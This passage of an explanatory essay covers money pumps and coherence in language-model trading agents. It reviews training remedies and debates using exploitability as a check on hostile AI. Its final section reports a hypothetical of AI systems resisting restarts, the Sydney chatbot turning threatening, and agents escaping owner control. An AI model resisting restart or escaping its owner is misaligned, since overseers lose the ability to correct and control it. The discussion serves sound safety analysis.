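These purchases pass Afriat's test, since the agent could not have afforded the second set with the small budget. But both times, it buys more of whichever bet costs more. For a risk-averse agent, the first purchase makes sense only if the probability of rain is at least 60%, and the second only if it is at most 40%. Andrews's penalty is 0.25 here, because reducing the larger amount in each comparison by a quarter, from 4 to 3, removes the conflict.

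There is some evidence that training improves coherence. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts and found fewer arbitrage violations on the tests by Paleka and colleagues, although they hadn't trained for consistency. This may be because a reward based on squared error pushes answers towards coherence. If a model gives 0.60 to both rain and no rain, its squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Answering 0.50 to both would reduce the total to 0.50 in either case.

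Andrews also cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who trained models on a form of self-consistency over time. Roughly, a model's current forecast must match the average of the forecasts it would give after seeing more data. Of these results, this one comes closest to a remedy for Dutch books that work across a morning and an evening session.

The evidence from training on consistent choices is less direct. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) trained Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts numerical series, on the purchases of 50,000 artificial shoppers, all of which passed Afriat's test. The model then predicted the choices of 154 real people in an experiment, and its error fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17 to 18% over longer periods. Only 20 of those people were fully consistent themselves, so the result shows that training on consistent artificial choices helps a model predict real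 people's choices, but not that it makes the model's own choices consistent.

Aguiar and Kashaev also criticise Andrews's proposal because a penalty for inconsistent purchases might interfere with training in unexpected ways, and a developer has to decide how heavily to weight it. They add that the budget-shrinking measure depends strongly on how the test is designed. Andrews and Sarkar point out that ordinary rewards score one answer at a time, so they give the model little incentive to take related questions into account. They suggest scoring a whole set of answers by its arbitrage profit.

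A model that has zero penalty on the training questions can still be inconsistent elsewhere. Suppose a developer tests the model's weather forecasts in English and in French, but always in separate sets. The model could give rain 0.60 and no rain 0.40 in English, and the reverse in French. Each set would be coherent, so the penalty would be zero, but a trader could buy a bet on rain in French for 0.40 and sell it in English for 0.60. Andrews recommends putting several wordings of each problem in the same test, and perhaps having a second model search for problems that the first gets wrong. This would fix the inconsistencies that the second model finds, but a trader could still look for others.

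Andrews points out that a model could satisfy every axiom of coherence and still have terrible beliefs or aims. For example, an AI shopkeeper that always values a customer's gratitude above any sum of money has consistent preferences, but it will give away its goods to gain that gratitude.

### Whether exploitability is worth keeping

So far, the firm's agent has worked for the firm. Goldstein imagines that by 2040 language models outperform people at every task and control large resources, and that their goals begin to conflict with ours. If the models are still open to money pumps, people could take most of those resources through a series of trades. He argues that this would work even on a system that knew about the weakness, because the weakness comes from how it produces its answers.

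Goldstein also thinks that shorter conversations may be safer, even though a long conversation lets a model's preferences settle into a consistent pattern, which protects it from pumps. His example is Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in 2023. It became erratic and threatening in long conversations, so Microsoft limited their length. But he warns that an agent whose goals formed during one conversation might resist a restart, because it can't expect the next one to share them.

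Money pumps have serious weaknesses as a means of controlling a hostile AI system. They would work only if the system kept trading with the people trying to ruin it, those people could collect their winnings, and the system lacked the defences described above. Several of those defences need only a short program, which a system able to run a large part of the economy could write. Even without such a program, the losses may be small. Opponents would have to place about $480 million of bets to take a guaranteed $1 million from an agent as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B, and a spread of a few cents would probably stop them. Anyone else, including criminals, could exploit the same weakness, and they could start while the agent was still working for its owner.

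Others expect advanced systems to lose the weakness anyway, because being exploitable is a disadvantage. They think such systems will tend to become expected-utility maximisers, which money pumps can't harm. Goldstein replies that the architecture of a system built on predicting text prevents it from becoming one. His reply depends on the claim that such models must have cyclic preferences, but models that always pick the likeliest answer need not have them. The reply also covers only the model, and a firm can put an inconsistent model behind a price list or a record of trades. The combination can be safe even if the model never improves.

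The prediction also goes too far because an agent can avoid sure loss without maximising expected utility. Sessions with incomplete preferences are safe from pumps if they accept only strict improvements. More capable models also haven't reliably been more resistant so far, so firms that want protection will probably have to build it. GPT-OSS-120B, which was about a year old, was more coherent than every frontier model that Andrews and Sarkar tested. In Zhang's benchmark, GPT-5 gave in to customers more often than the older GPT-4o.

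There is a strong case for protecting an agent that trades on someone's behalf, because the principal bears every loss and has better ways to keep control of the agent than leaving it open to exploitation by strangers. The principal can withdraw the agent's access to money or limit how much it may trade, and trade limits protect against both a hostile trader and a hostile agent.

Goldstein's argument affects which defences to choose. Coherence training changes the model, so a model that escaped its owner's control would keep the protection. A record, a price list or an approval program stays with the firm, which can withdraw it. A firm that shares Goldstein's worry could rely on these and leave the model as it is, though an agent capable of escaping could presumably build similar defences for itself.
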